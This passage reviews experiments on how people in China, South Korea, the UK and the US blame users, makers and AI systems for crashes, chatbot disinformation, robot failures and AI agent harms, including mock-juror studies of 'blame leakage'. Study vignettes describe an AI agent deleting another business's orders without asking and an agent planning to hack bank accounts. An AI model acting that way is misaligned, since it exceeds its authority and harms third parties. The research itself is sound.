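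Participants held the users of driverless cars more responsible than the passenger in a taxi with a human driver. When five of the experiments were pooled, the difference was 1.07 standard deviations for the owner of a private driverless car and 0.67 for the passenger in a driverless taxi. These are large differences for people who only rode in the car. Participants still put most of the responsibility on the other party.

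One weakness of the comparison is that the taxi passenger might have received fewer points because a driver, who is at the wheel and can be careless, is easier to blame than a distant carmaker. Zhai and colleagues also ran a version in which participants rated the person in the car on a separate scale, and the difference was at least as large. The method of dividing points is therefore unlikely to have produced the effect, though participants could still have been influenced by the human driver in the taxi story.

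The effect also appeared when participants imagined themselves as the user, which is surprising because people usually judge themselves leniently. It was weaker when the user had called the car with a phone and was still waiting for it. Participants still held the owner of a private car more responsible than the taxi passengers, by at least half a point out of 10. But they no longer rated passengers waiting for a driverless taxi differently from those waiting for an ordinary one.

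### What differed between China and South Korea

Two of the seven experiments directly compared participants in China (395) and South Korea (360). Participants in both countries held users of driverless cars more responsible than taxi passengers. Across both cases, Koreans rated the responsibility of the person in the car an average of 0.79 points out of 10 higher than the Chinese did. This difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) after adjustment for age, sex and possession of a driving licence.

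Because the points had to add up to 10, Koreans also gave the companies and taxi drivers 0.79 points less. Theories about blaming groups don't predict this difference, since they usually treat both countries as collectivist. Koreans may simply have divided the points more evenly, which would have raised the score of the person in the car, who received less than half the points in both countries. The samples also came from different online panels, and the Koreans were 41 years old on average, compared with 30 for the Chinese.

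The interaction between country and kind of ride was not significant (p = 0.099), but this is not strong evidence that people in the two countries judged the three situations alike. The kind of ride accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in Chinese answers and 8 per cent in Korean ones. With about 125 people per story in each country, the experiment would have had less than a 40 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the countries if the true gap between owners and taxi passengers were 0.3 standard deviations larger in China.

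Before reading about the crash, participants rated how much control the person in the car had over the driving. Those who saw more control also tended to assign more responsibility, and this correlation was stronger in China (0.41) than in South Korea (0.21), with confidence intervals that do not overlap. Perceived control therefore seems to have mattered more to Chinese participants. Zhai and colleagues did not set out to test this difference, however, so it needs a separate study before anyone treats it as cultural.

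### Why people blame a passenger

Zhai and colleagues expected participants to believe, wrongly, that users of driverless cars have some control over the driving. But participants in both countries thought all three people had about the same amount of control. Since all three were passengers, control cannot explain a difference between them. This is consistent with the 2023 survey, in which control helped to explain why responsibility fell as automation rose, because supervisors, backup drivers and passengers do differ in control.

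The last experiment, with 369 Chinese participants, tested the role of foresight in judgments of responsibility. Participants said how much the person in the car should have foreseen such an accident and its consequences. They expected the most foresight from the owner of a driverless car and the least from the passenger in a regular taxi. They rated the owner about 2.0 points more responsible than the regular taxi passenger, and the passenger in a driverless taxi about 1.1 points more responsible. In the researchers' statistical model, expected foresight accounted for 40 to 45 per cent of each difference.

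On this explanation, people blame the passenger for choosing to get into a risky machine. This explanation fits the path model if people think passengers have a duty not to take that risk. But participants answered the foresight questions after assigning responsibility, so they may have been justifying an answer they had already given. Saying the passenger should have expected the crash is also close to blaming them. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that distrust of driverless cars, or the passenger's closeness to the accident, could also contribute. They did not test foresight in South Korea, where perceived control seemed to matter less and something else may have mattered more.

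### When the human and the car share the driving

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked Americans to judge stories about cars with two drivers, a main driver that operates the car and a second that steps in to correct mistakes. The main driver is the human in some stories and the machine in others. Participants rated the user and either the car or the company that made it from 0 to 100, both for blame and for causing a pedestrian's death.

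In one type of crash, the main driver is on a safe course, but the second driver wrongly takes over and steers into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the second driver about 60 points more than the main driver, and it made no reliable difference whether the second driver was a human or a machine. In the other type, the main driver heads towards the pedestrian and the second driver fails to step in, so both make a mistake. In each of the first two experiments, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine for this type of crash.

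The size of this gap depended heavily on the sample and how the crash was described. It was about 11 points when Awad and colleagues presented the crash as a newspaper article, but only 2.6 points when they repeated that version with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, and most demographic groups blamed the user more, but a jury drawn from such a population would barely distinguish between the two on average. The paper's warning that juries will let manufacturers off too lightly rests mainly on the direction of the effect, and its size in the national sample gives less cause for alarm.

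*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) describes two experiments with 198 and 317 online participants, some of them in the UK. Participants blamed a machine driver more than a human driver for the same mistake, though the difference was small, roughly 0.3 standard deviations. They blamed both kinds of driver most for mistakes in simple situations and least for mistakes in complex ones. They also blamed the machine more than the human in situations it had never encountered before.

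Franklin and colleagues could not establish why participants blamed machines more than humans. Participants expected machines to make mistakes slightly more often than humans, so they did not think machines were better drivers. They may still have held machines to a higher standard. *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) reports that Liu and Du (2022) also found that people blame automation more than humans for similar mistakes.

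The two sets of findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Awad and colleagues asked who deserves more blame when a human and a machine cause a crash together. Franklin and colleagues asked whether a machine that drives alone deserves more blame than a human who drives alone. The same person could blame the machine more when each drives alone and still blame the human more in a shared crash. Awad and colleagues' figures suggest this, since a fully automated car that hit a pedestrian received an average of 76 points, but a machine that shared the driving with a human received 60 as the main driver and 49 as the second driver.

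Mei and colleagues found both patterns in a single country. They asked 301 UK residents, and then a nationally representative sample of 988, about driving and air traffic control. Participants read that the AI was a tool for a human operator, a trainee under human supervision or a manager in full control. They rated from 1 to 10 how much they would blame the human and the AI for a failure.

Participants blamed the AI more than the human when the AI was a tool or a manager, and the human more when the AI was a trainee. The pattern was the same for cars and aircraft. Blaming a tool more than the person using it is odd, and the questions may partly explain it. Participants apparently rated blame before learning exactly what had gone wrong, so some may have been expressing a general distrust of AI. They trusted the human more than the AI whatever the AI's role.

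### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the operator damages that person's reputation and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. A typical case would be a backup driver who has watched a car drive itself for hours and gets a second's warning before a crash.

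If the idea is right, evidence should show that people blame the operator even when the operator could do little, and that they blame the machine or its maker less when an operator is present.

The best evidence that people blame a nearly powerless operator comes from Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They recruited 250 people with driving licences through Prolific but do not report their nationalities. In the story they used, a partially automated car drives without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so and the car crashes. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying full attention, looking for a podcast, reading the news, or daydreaming about dinner or a holiday.

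Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to take control, but still held them about 10 points out of 100 more responsible than attentive drivers. They held the driver far more responsible than the manufacturer (by an estimated 56 points) or the car (by an estimated 65). It made no significant difference whether drivers had chosen to do something else or their minds had wandered.

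Drivers who read the news at the wheel could be considered careless and therefore at fault for their own reduced ability. This argument is weaker for drivers whose minds wander, which research suggests is hard to avoid during long periods of supervision, and for drivers who were paying attention all along. Participants did not hear about that research, though, and may have thought that staying alert is easy. Most had rarely or never driven a partially automated car. Many explained their answers by saying that the driver had chosen to use the system and should have known what it required. Zhai and colleagues' Chinese participants seemed to reason similarly about passengers.

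Awad and colleagues found that the car or its maker received less blame when a human shared the driving than when machines did all of it. This drop may be partly fair, because a machine that shares the driving makes only one of the two mistakes. In the Australian study, the manufacturer's blame was 4.1 for a semi-autonomous car and 5.3 for a fully autonomous one. A human driver therefore seems to protect manufacturers somewhat, but makers of semi-autonomous cars still received much more blame than the maker of an ordinary car.

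Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes*, analysed public comments on the Uber crash and then varied its details in an experiment. In both the comments and the experiment, people held the test driver more responsible than the company. The driver was distracted, however, so the case cannot show how people would judge an attentive driver who had no time to react.

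The taxi comparison supports a weaker version of the moral crumple zone idea. Chinese and Korean participants gave passengers some responsibility for a machine they could not control at all, but still gave the manufacturer most of it. The idea is therefore best supported at the middle levels of automation, where the human has a steering wheel but little chance to use it.

### Nationality or design

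The table sets out how the experiments differed.

| Study | Country | Who was driving | Who made the mistake | Parties participants could blame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues (2023) | China, South Korea | Human and car, or car alone | Modelled on a crash in which both did | Human and manufacturer | Less responsibility for the human as automation rises; shared at Level 3 |
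| Zhai and colleagues (2024) | China, South Korea | Car alone, or taxi driver | Car, in the driverless versions | User and one other party | Other party more responsible, but user more than a taxi passenger |
| Awad and colleagues | United States | Human and car | One of them | User and car or company | Whoever made the mistake |
| Awad and colleagues | United States | Human and car | Both | User and car or company | Human blamed more |
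| Franklin and colleagues | Mixed, including UK | Human alone or car alone | The only driver | The only driver | Machine blamed more than a human |
| Beckers and colleagues | Not reported | Car, with human supervising | Car reaches its limits, human fails to take over | Driver, car, manufacturer | Driver most responsible |
| Pöllänen and colleagues | Australia | Human, both or car | Not stated | Driver or user, pedestrian, car, manufacturer, government | Driver blamed most at middle level, manufacturer at full automation |
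| Mei and colleagues | United Kingdom | Human, AI under supervision or AI | Not clear to participants | Human and AI | Human blamed more only when supervising |

Differences in study design explain most of the disagreement between the studies. When a human and a machine share control, Americans, Australians and Britons tend to blame the human most, and Chinese and Korean participants assign the human substantial responsibility. When the machine drives alone, people in Australia, Britain, China and South Korea put most of the blame on it or its maker. Participants in Franklin and colleagues' experiments blamed machines more than humans, apparently because the story included nobody else to compare the machine with.

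Changing the story also reversed the result within one country. Britons blamed the human more than the AI when the AI was a trainee, but blamed the AI more when it was a manager. Americans blamed the machine more than the human when only the machine had made a mistake, but blamed the human more when both had. By contrast, people in China and South Korea who read the same story gave the user different amounts of responsibility but ranked users and taxi passengers in the same order.

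These experiments do not rule out cultural differences between East Asia and the West, because none of them used the same crash story in both. The theories about character, groups and rank mostly predict a contrast between East Asia and the United States, rather than between neighbours such as China and South Korea. National rules could also lead people in different countries to assign blame differently. For example, China Daily reports that under Chinese guidelines from 2025, the system in a fully automated car is expected to bear full responsibility for safe driving unless the driver intervenes.

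Comparing effect sizes across the single-country studies would not settle the matter either. Some participants rated blame from 1 to 7, some rated it out of 100, and others divided 10 points. Even among Americans rating the same kind of crash on the same scale, the extra blame for the human ranged from about 17 points to under 3. A 10-point gap in a Chinese study could therefore be larger or smaller than the American gap, depending on which American sample was used for comparison.

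## Chatbots and service robots compared across countries

Two studies each presented the same case to people in both East Asia and the West, which the driving experiments did not do. One case involves a chatbot that writes false information, and the other involves a robot that mishandles questions about prescriptions.

### A false blog post in four countries

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore to judge a blogger called Robin. In one version of the story, Robin writes a post by hand using information from the internet. In another, Robin uses a standard chatbot such as ChatGPT, and in a third, a personalised chatbot with extra training on Robin's earlier writing. In every version, Robin skims the post and then publishes it.

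About half of the participants read that the post was full of useful information. The other 918 read that it was full of disinformation that could harm many people, and they rated how much blame Robin deserved, from 0 (none) to 100 (all of it). The table shows their ratings for each way Robin produced the harmful post.

| Change in Robin's blame | UK | US | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
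| Standard chatbot instead of writing by hand | +11.4 | +5.5 | −3.1 | no data |
| Personalised chatbot instead of writing by hand | +13.2 | +2.7 | +2.2 | no data |
| Personalised instead of standard chatbot | +1.8 | −2.7 | +5.3 | +3.7 |

UK participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using a chatbot than for writing by hand (d = 0.67 for the standard chatbot and 0.78 for the personalised one). In the US and China, neither chatbot made a reliable difference to blame.

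Earp and colleagues predicted that people would blame users of the two chatbots about equally, because Robin's fault is carelessness and the type of chatbot doesn't change that. The results in the UK, the US and Singapore fit this prediction. Chinese participants blamed Robin slightly more for using the personalised chatbot than the standard one (p = 0.045), but this difference was no longer significant (p = 0.096) once the researchers controlled for experience with chatbots, concern about AI replacing people and general attitudes to technology. The UK results held under the same controls.

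Many participants thought Robin should have checked the post. "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility", one American wrote.

Chatbots had a clearer effect on credit for the useful post. Using the standard chatbot lowered Robin's credit by 19 points in the UK, 25 in the US and 12 in China, but it did not reduce Robin's blame for the bad post. The reduction in credit was significantly smaller with the personalised chatbot in the UK and the US, and was not reliable in any of the three countries.

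### How firm the national differences are

Earp and colleagues filed a public plan before collecting their data that treated the four countries as repeats of one experiment. Their comparisons between countries were exploratory, and they tested the effect of the chatbots separately within each country. As with the war crime story, separate tests do not establish that two countries differ.

The published figures allow a rough direct test of whether the effect differs between the two countries. The paper gives a t value for each difference, which is the difference divided by its standard error. The standard error for the standard chatbot's effect is therefore 11.39 / 4.02, or about 2.8 points, in the UK, and about 2.2 points in China. The effect was 14.5 points higher in the UK than in China, and the standard error of that gap is √(2.8² + 2.2²), or about 3.6 points. The gap is about four times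 its standard error, and chance would very rarely produce one that large.

For the standard chatbot, the UK and US effects differ by about 6 points with a standard error of 3.9, so the difference could easily be chance. The US increase of 5.5 points would have been significant by itself, but it was not after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. For the personalised chatbot, the UK effect was larger than both the US and Chinese effects by 10 or 11 points, roughly three times the standard error.

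This interaction with country is stronger evidence of a national difference in blame than anything in the mine or war crime studies, but it concerns how people judge a human who uses AI rather than the AI itself. The US and China had almost the same result for the personalised chatbot, while the UK differed from both. This pattern doesn't fit the usual contrast between East and West, and none of the theories about character, groups or rank predicts it.

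Differences between the samples don't readily explain the gap between the UK and the US. Earp and colleagues recruited both groups through Prolific, and the average age in each was about 47. They excluded 30 per cent of the UK participants and 28 per cent of the Americans, mostly for failing a comprehension check. Sample differences are harder to rule out in the comparison with China, because the Chinese participants came from a different recruitment site and only 6 per cent of them failed the comprehension check, compared with 23 per cent in the UK. If people who misread the story also tend to judge it differently, excluding more of them in one country could shift that country's average.

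Blame ratings may also have been too close to the top of the scale for the use of a chatbot to raise them much. In the UK, the US and China, blame ratings had a standard deviation of about 16 or 17 points, compared with 20 to 26 for credit. Blame would vary less if many participants gave Robin close to 100 whichever tool Robin used.

The extra blame for the personalised chatbot in China is much less certain. Singapore's result is in the same direction and nearly as large. If personalisation had the same effect in all four countries, their results would still differ this much by chance about one time in eight. Earp and colleagues suggest that some participants may have traced the disinformation to errors or biases in Robin's earlier writing. That would be a sensible reason to blame Robin more, but it isn't specific to China.

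It also cannot explain the UK result, since UK participants blamed Robin almost as much for using the standard chatbot, which had learned nothing from Robin. They may have thought that relying on a chatbot is careless in itself, or that people who rely on one have a stronger duty to check the text. Under the path model, either belief would raise blame. Researchers could test this by asking participants how often they expect a chatbot to be wrong and how carefully Robin should have read the post.

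Data from Singapore could have helped show whether the Chinese pattern extends to another Asian country, but because of a programming error, participants there who read about the handwritten post saw information about chatbots before they rated Robin. Earp and colleagues discarded that group, so China is the only Asian country in which they could compare using a chatbot with writing by hand. The data are from July to September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. If the UK reaction was partly suspicion of a new tool, it may have faded since.

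### The missing ratings of the chatbot and its developer

Participants rated only Robin, not the chatbot or the company that built it. A UK participant who blamed Robin heavily may have blamed the company just as heavily, so the results do not show that people in the UK excuse AI developers. The experiment also could not test whether Chinese participants would blame the company more than British or American participants would, as the theory about blaming groups predicts.

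The label at the top of the scale, "All of it", makes this harder to interpret. It suggests a share of a fixed total, so a participant who thought the developer deserved some of the blame might have avoided giving Robin 100. Because only the chatbot versions have an AI developer to share the blame with, the label should have lowered Robin's ratings in those versions. That makes the increase in the UK more striking, and the label could have hidden a smaller increase elsewhere.

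*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* reports separate responsibility ratings for a company, its AI and the patients in a story. Participants held the company most responsible, at 70 out of 100 on average, followed by the AI at 49 and the patients at 43. The AI's average is misleading because its ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100. Participants with more experience of AI held the AI less responsible, but experience had no clear connection with ratings of the company or the patients. People in one country could therefore blame an AI less than people in another just because they have used AI more.

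### A robot that mishandles a question

Zhang and Lee (2025) compared how 330 participants in the US and 368 in South Korea reacted when a robot failed at a task, in *But You Shouldn't Blame Me*. *Sorry, It Was My Fault* (Zhang, 2021) describes the American part of the research in detail. Participants watched videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, answering questions about prescriptions as a healthcare assistant. The videos showed the conversation from the human's point of view, and participants imagined being that person.

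NAO failed in one of three ways. In a logic failure, a robot does something relevant but wrong, such as fetching four building blocks instead of three. In a semantic failure, it does something irrelevant, such as singing a song instead of picking up a stick. In a syntax failure, it doesn't respond at all. NAO then did one of the following:

- apologised and blamed itself (an internal-attribution apology)
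- apologised but blamed something else (an external-attribution apology)
- denied that it was at fault
- made no attempt to repair trust.

There was also a video in which NAO made no mistake. Each American participant watched three of the thirteen videos, in random order.

Zhang and Lee used four measures of what participants thought had caused the failure, but did not ask how much they blamed the robot. *Locus* is whether the cause lay inside or outside the robot, and *stability* is whether it was lasting or temporary. *External controllability* is whether the robot could control the cause, and *personal controllability* is whether the person talking to the robot could. Zhang calls an explanation benevolent if it treats the cause as outside the robot, temporary and beyond the robot's control.

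These beliefs contribute to blame but are not blame itself, and the developer could also be responsible for a cause "inside the robot". *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) tested apologies from chatbots. Many participants did not treat the system as a single thing and thought responsibility might lie with the code, the programmers or the company. Zhang and Lee's scale cannot distinguish among these three.

### Why Korean participants reacted more harshly

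Korean participants reacted more negatively than Americans to all three types of failure and explained the failures less charitably. Zhang and Lee call the stronger reaction unexpected. If the theory about character and circumstances extends from China to South Korea, and if people see the robot as an actor, the reaction also conflicts with that theory, because Koreans should have been more willing than Americans to look for causes outside the robot.

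The explanations participants gave may account for part of the difference, because a person who thinks a fault is permanent has good reason to expect it again. In the American data, seeing the cause as temporary was the only one of the four measures clearly associated with more trust in NAO's competence. Whether participants placed the cause inside or outside the robot did not predict trust. Together, the four measures explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in trust in NAO's competence.

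Expectations could also matter. Zhang cites research suggesting that people expect machines to perform almost perfectly and overreact when they don't. If Koreans expect more of robots, the same mistake would disappoint them more. But Koreans may have had a lower opinion of NAO before it failed, given the less positive views of robots in the review that Karpus and colleagues cite. Only a larger drop from their ratings of the video without a mistake would show that Koreans react more strongly to the failure itself.

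The difference between the countries may instead come from the samples. Zhang recruited the US sample from communication courses at one university between 2 February and 6 May 2021. The students were 20 years old on average, about two thirds were women, and 16 per cent were not American. Zhang excluded 39 of the 330 from the analysis because their answers were incomplete. Zhang's thesis reports these students' results without any Korean participants, so the cross-country comparison came later. It is unclear when the Korean participants took part. If it was at a different time, a change in people's experience of robots could look like a difference between cultures.

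The experiment also had no human assistant making the same mistakes, and Korean participants might be just as hard on a careless pharmacist.

Americans and Koreans responded to the robot's apologies and denials in broadly similar ways. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2023) found in *Sorry, it was my fault* that a denial left Americans with less trust than no repair at all, and that a self-blaming apology worked better than a denial. The countries differed most when the robot had failed to respond. In that case, self-blaming apologies worked significantly better than denials among Koreans, which they see as consistent with Korean social norms. But the American students also tended to trust the unresponsive robot's integrity more after such an apology than after a denial (4.7 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale), though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The two countries may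 therefore differ only in degree.

Koreans responded no better than Americans to a robot's apology that blamed something else, although research on apologies between people had suggested that they would. Norms for human apologies may not carry over to robots, even in a country where those norms are strong.

### Medicine, customer service and agents that act for a user

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no other experiment comparing blame across countries for harm caused by a chatbot in medicine, customer service or companionship, or by an AI agent acting for a user. The nearest studies either compare countries on measures other than blame or examine responsibility without comparing countries.

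*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed patients in several countries about their attitudes to AI, which may not predict how they react when an AI diagnosis is wrong. *Trust repair after failures in online health consultation services* (Chen, Luo and Yin) is closer to the robot study. Its 512 participants judged an AI doctor that attributed a failure either to itself or to something else. The experiment also varied whether the AI doctor offered information or emotional support and whether it seemed human. Running a version of this experiment in two countries could test whether the Korean reaction to NAO extends to chatbots that give medical advice.

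*Perception of Responsibility for AI Service Failures* (2025), published in a Korean psychology journal, compares customer service failures by an AI with failures by a human, which Zhang and Lee did not do. It also tests whether the results depend on people's moral foundations, the basic concerns, such as fairness or loyalty, behind their moral judgments. If those concerns change how people assign responsibility to an AI, researchers could measure them in each country and check whether they explain a national difference, instead of inferring a cause from nationality alone.

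The largest omission is AI agents, which can act without the user making the kind of decision for which participants blamed Robin. Robin read the post, however hastily, and chose to publish it, whereas the user in the bank story asked only for money and never saw the plan to hack the accounts. Carro and Lagnado asked their participants how likely the loss would have been without each party. The average answer was 16 out of 100 without the AI and 38 without the user, so these participants saw the AI as more necessary to the loss.

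Carro and Lagnado did not compare their British and American participants. That comparison would be useful because, in Robin's story, UK participants were the only ones who clearly blamed a person more for relying on AI. They might blame someone just as much for letting an agent act unsupervised, or less because the agent made the harmful choice. Researchers could find out by adding a version in which an agent writes and publishes the post without showing it to Robin, and asking people in each country to rate Robin, the agent and the developer separately.

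## Mock jurors and real cases

Participants in most experiments could give an AI system as much blame as they liked. A court cannot hold an AI system liable, because it is not a legal person and cannot be sued or pay compensation. Jurors in a real trial have to divide the fault among people and organisations, so their verdicts do not show how much blame they would have given to the AI.

### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

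In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Tin Trung Nguyen and colleagues let mock jurors assign fault to an AI and then removed that option. The 199 participants, recruited through Prolific, were all US residents with at least a bachelor's degree. Each judged two of four civil cases, for 398 judgments in total. In every case, someone lost $100,000 and sued both the user of a generative AI system and the company that developed and deployed it.

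In one case, a restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website and gives it the password to a server he shares with an electronics shop. The server is full, so the agent deletes old orders without asking, and most of them belong to the shop. The shop's owner had ignored two emails recommending a backup. In another case, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which learns passages from it and reveals them to strangers. The other two cases involve a faked kidnapping and a harmful weight-loss plan, and neither includes evidence that the AI's output caused the loss.

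The researchers first taught participants what counts as legal fault. A party is at fault only if a careful person would have acted differently, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. The experiment then had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI.
2. They learned that an AI cannot bear legal fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
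3. They learned how the law turns fault into compensation, and divided the fault once more while a calculator on the screen displayed what each defendant might owe.

In the first phase, 190 participants passed the checks in both of their cases, and 69 of them (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Counting judgments instead of people, participants gave the AI some fault in 97 of 389 (25 per cent). The share was nearly 40 per cent for the deleted orders and the leaked novel, but only 10 to 16 per cent for the other two cases. Participants therefore seem to have considered what the AI did, even though the law would not let them hold it liable.

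People who thought everyday AI systems were more able to plan or feel were hardly more likely to find the AI at fault (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero). This is weak evidence against the idea that people find machines more at fault in countries where they see more of a mind in machines, though the study included only Americans.

In the second phase, participants reassigned the AI's share of fault, and who received it matters to the victim. In the case of the leaked novel, three participants began with the same division of fault, but each redistributed the AI's 15 points differently.

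| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, all three participants | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Phase 2, first participant | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Phase 2, second participant | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Phase 2, third participant | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first participant moved the AI's whole share to the company. The second scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The third gave the victim and the user much more fault than before, and the company less.

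Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share ends up with the victim or the user, and they measured it in two ways. One assumes that the company should absorb everything, so the second and third participants both count as leaking blame. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had found the AI at fault, or 73 per cent. The other treats proportional scaling as neutral, so only the third participant counts. By this measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 per cent. (The researchers dropped two judgments that had given the AI all the fault, which left nothing to scale.)

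The range from 27 to 73 per cent therefore reflects different views of what the company owes, rather than a margin of error. If an AI agent is like an employee, the company should be liable for all of the agent's fault, and the higher figure applies. The lower figure applies if the agent is more like a bankrupt defendant, whose unpaid share American courts usually divide among the other parties in proportion to their fault.

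Both percentages cover only the judgments that had blamed the AI. Among all judgments that passed the checks, leakage occurred in 18 per cent by the first measure and 7 per cent by the second. Some of the leakage may also be people changing their minds. Nobody divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so we cannot tell how much the answers would have changed anyway.

The path model predicted well how participants would rank the parties by fault. In the second phase, Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of parties who had both contributed to the harm unintentionally. The party that participants thought had a greater duty or ability to prevent the harm received at least as much fault in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with 58 per cent when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. The model was much worse at predicting when two parties would receive similar shares of fault.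 Jurors in two countries could therefore reason in the same way and rank the parties in the same order, but still assign percentages that lead to quite different payments.

### What ten points can cost a victim

Suppose a juror in a $100,000 case gives the company 60 per cent of the fault, the user 30 per cent, the AI 10 per cent and the victim none. If the juror can no longer blame the AI and moves its 10 points to the victim, the effect on compensation depends on the legal rule. Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault, in this case to $90,000. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault receives nothing.

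| Who receives the AI's 10 points | Victim / company / user | Comparative negligence | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0 / 70 / 30 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Victim | 10 / 60 / 30 | $90,000 | $0 |

With the same juror and the same view of the facts, the victim thus loses $10,000 under one rule and $100,000 under the other. The shift also counts as leakage by both of the researchers' measures, because a victim's share of zero remains zero when scaled up.

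Moving the 10 points to the user can hurt the victim too. If each defendant has to pay only its own share and the user has no money, the victim collects $60,000 from the company instead of $70,000. In the experiment, blame leaked to the user somewhat more often than to the victim. By the first measure, it leaked only to the user in 31 judgments, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17.

The third phase tested whether jurors might change their fault percentages to help the victim once they knew the effect on compensation. Some participants learned a rule with a cut-off, such as contributory negligence, and others learned only rules that change compensation gradually. In the first group, only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 in the second. Pooling all the rules, the researchers estimated that learning about a cut-off made a result favourable to the victim 3.9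 percentage points more likely, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to save the claim under a rule that bars claims by victims with half the fault, and gave almost the same reasons as before.

In this experiment, mock jurors therefore rarely undid the financial effects of leakage. The evidence is especially thin for contributory negligence, because only 14 of the 58 judgments under that rule started with the victim's fault between 1 and 20 per cent, where a small change could have changed the outcome. The participants also decided alone, while real jurors hear evidence for days and then deliberate together.

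### Judges and self-driving taxis

Judges decide some cases without a jury, and their training might make them treat a machine and a human alike. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested this in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* with 967 trial judges, nearly all American, at judicial education conferences. The judges read that a taxi had hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building had fooled either the driver or the sensors of a fully self-driving car. They also read that the same company owned both kinds of taxi and that the two had similar accident rates.

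In the first study, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. The judges divided the fault between her and the taxi. In the second, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and a different group of judges decided only how much to award for pain and suffering.

| | Self-driving taxi | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of fault given to the taxi | 52% | 43% |
| Judges who gave the taxi at least half the fault | 67% | 51% |
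| Average award | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 9 of 172 | 21 of 167 |

The nine-point difference in fault matters because all the judges in the first study worked under rules that give a pedestrian nothing if she bears more than half the fault. Two thirds of the judges would therefore have awarded her some compensation if a machine was driving, but only half would have if a human was.

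Rachlinski and Wistrich interpret both results as bias against self-driving cars. They acknowledge that the first could have a better explanation, since a machine's mistake may reflect poor testing by a team of engineers, while a human driver's mistake may take only a moment's inattention. That explanation would not justify the higher awards, because the injury was the same and the company had already accepted liability. But the evidence on awards is less clear, because the medians were identical and the difference in averages came mostly from the highest and lowest awards. About a fifth of the judges in that study gave no figure.

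The gap in fault also depended on who the human driver was. In Minnesota and Texas, the driver in the story was called Brad, DeShawn or Bonnie, and judges gave them 39, 43 and 47 per cent of the fault respectively. The self-driving taxi received significantly more fault than Brad or DeShawn, but not significantly more than Bonnie. Researchers who tested only one human driver could therefore find a large bias against machines or almost none, depending on the name they chose.

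Canada was the only other country in the study, and all 33 of its judges decided awards. Their median award was $55,000, close to the $50,000 in Ohio and far below the $250,000 among family court judges in New York. Awards varied much more within the United States than between Canada and Ohio. These figures combine both kinds of taxi, so they show only overall differences in awards, and 33 judges are far too few to test whether Canadians treat machines differently.

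The gap between awards against self-driving and human-driven taxis varied with the judges' political party. Republican judges awarded an average of $365,000 against the self-driving taxi and $172,000 against the human-driven one, while Democratic judges awarded $430,000 and $409,000. This difference between the parties was only just statistically significant in a group of 221 judges. If it is real, two groups of judges within one country differ in the way that theories of culture predict for whole nations.

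### A Korean trial with 6,200 mock judges

In a much larger South Korean experiment, *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people share this bias. They registered the trial with 6,200 adults from an online panel and finished it in March 2026. A search found no published results, so only the design and some remarks about a pilot study are available.

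Each participant watched short animations of six accidents at junctions at night and judged each one. In some cases a human drove the defendant's car, and in others the car was fully autonomous. Cho and colleagues also varied whether the autonomous car had an infrared camera that might have prevented the accident, whether it could predict and avoid accidents as well as a human or better, and how much the injured person was at fault. Participants divided the fault between the two sides, set an amount for pain and suffering, and rated their confidence in each decision.

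Most participants (4,200) acted as mock judges in a legal setting. Before judging, half of them watched a video about how civil courts work, and the other half watched one explaining that liability encourages companies to invest in safety. Comparing the two groups should show whether thinking about deterrence makes people harsher or more lenient towards autonomous cars. The other 2,000 participants watched no video and judged the same accidents in everyday language, with the word "responsibility" in place of legal terms.

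That last comparison could help connect the blame experiments with court decisions, because it should indicate whether people answer differently when they think they are applying the law. But Cho and colleagues added the everyday version later, with a separate sample. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the videos, the timing or the participants, as well as from the legal language.

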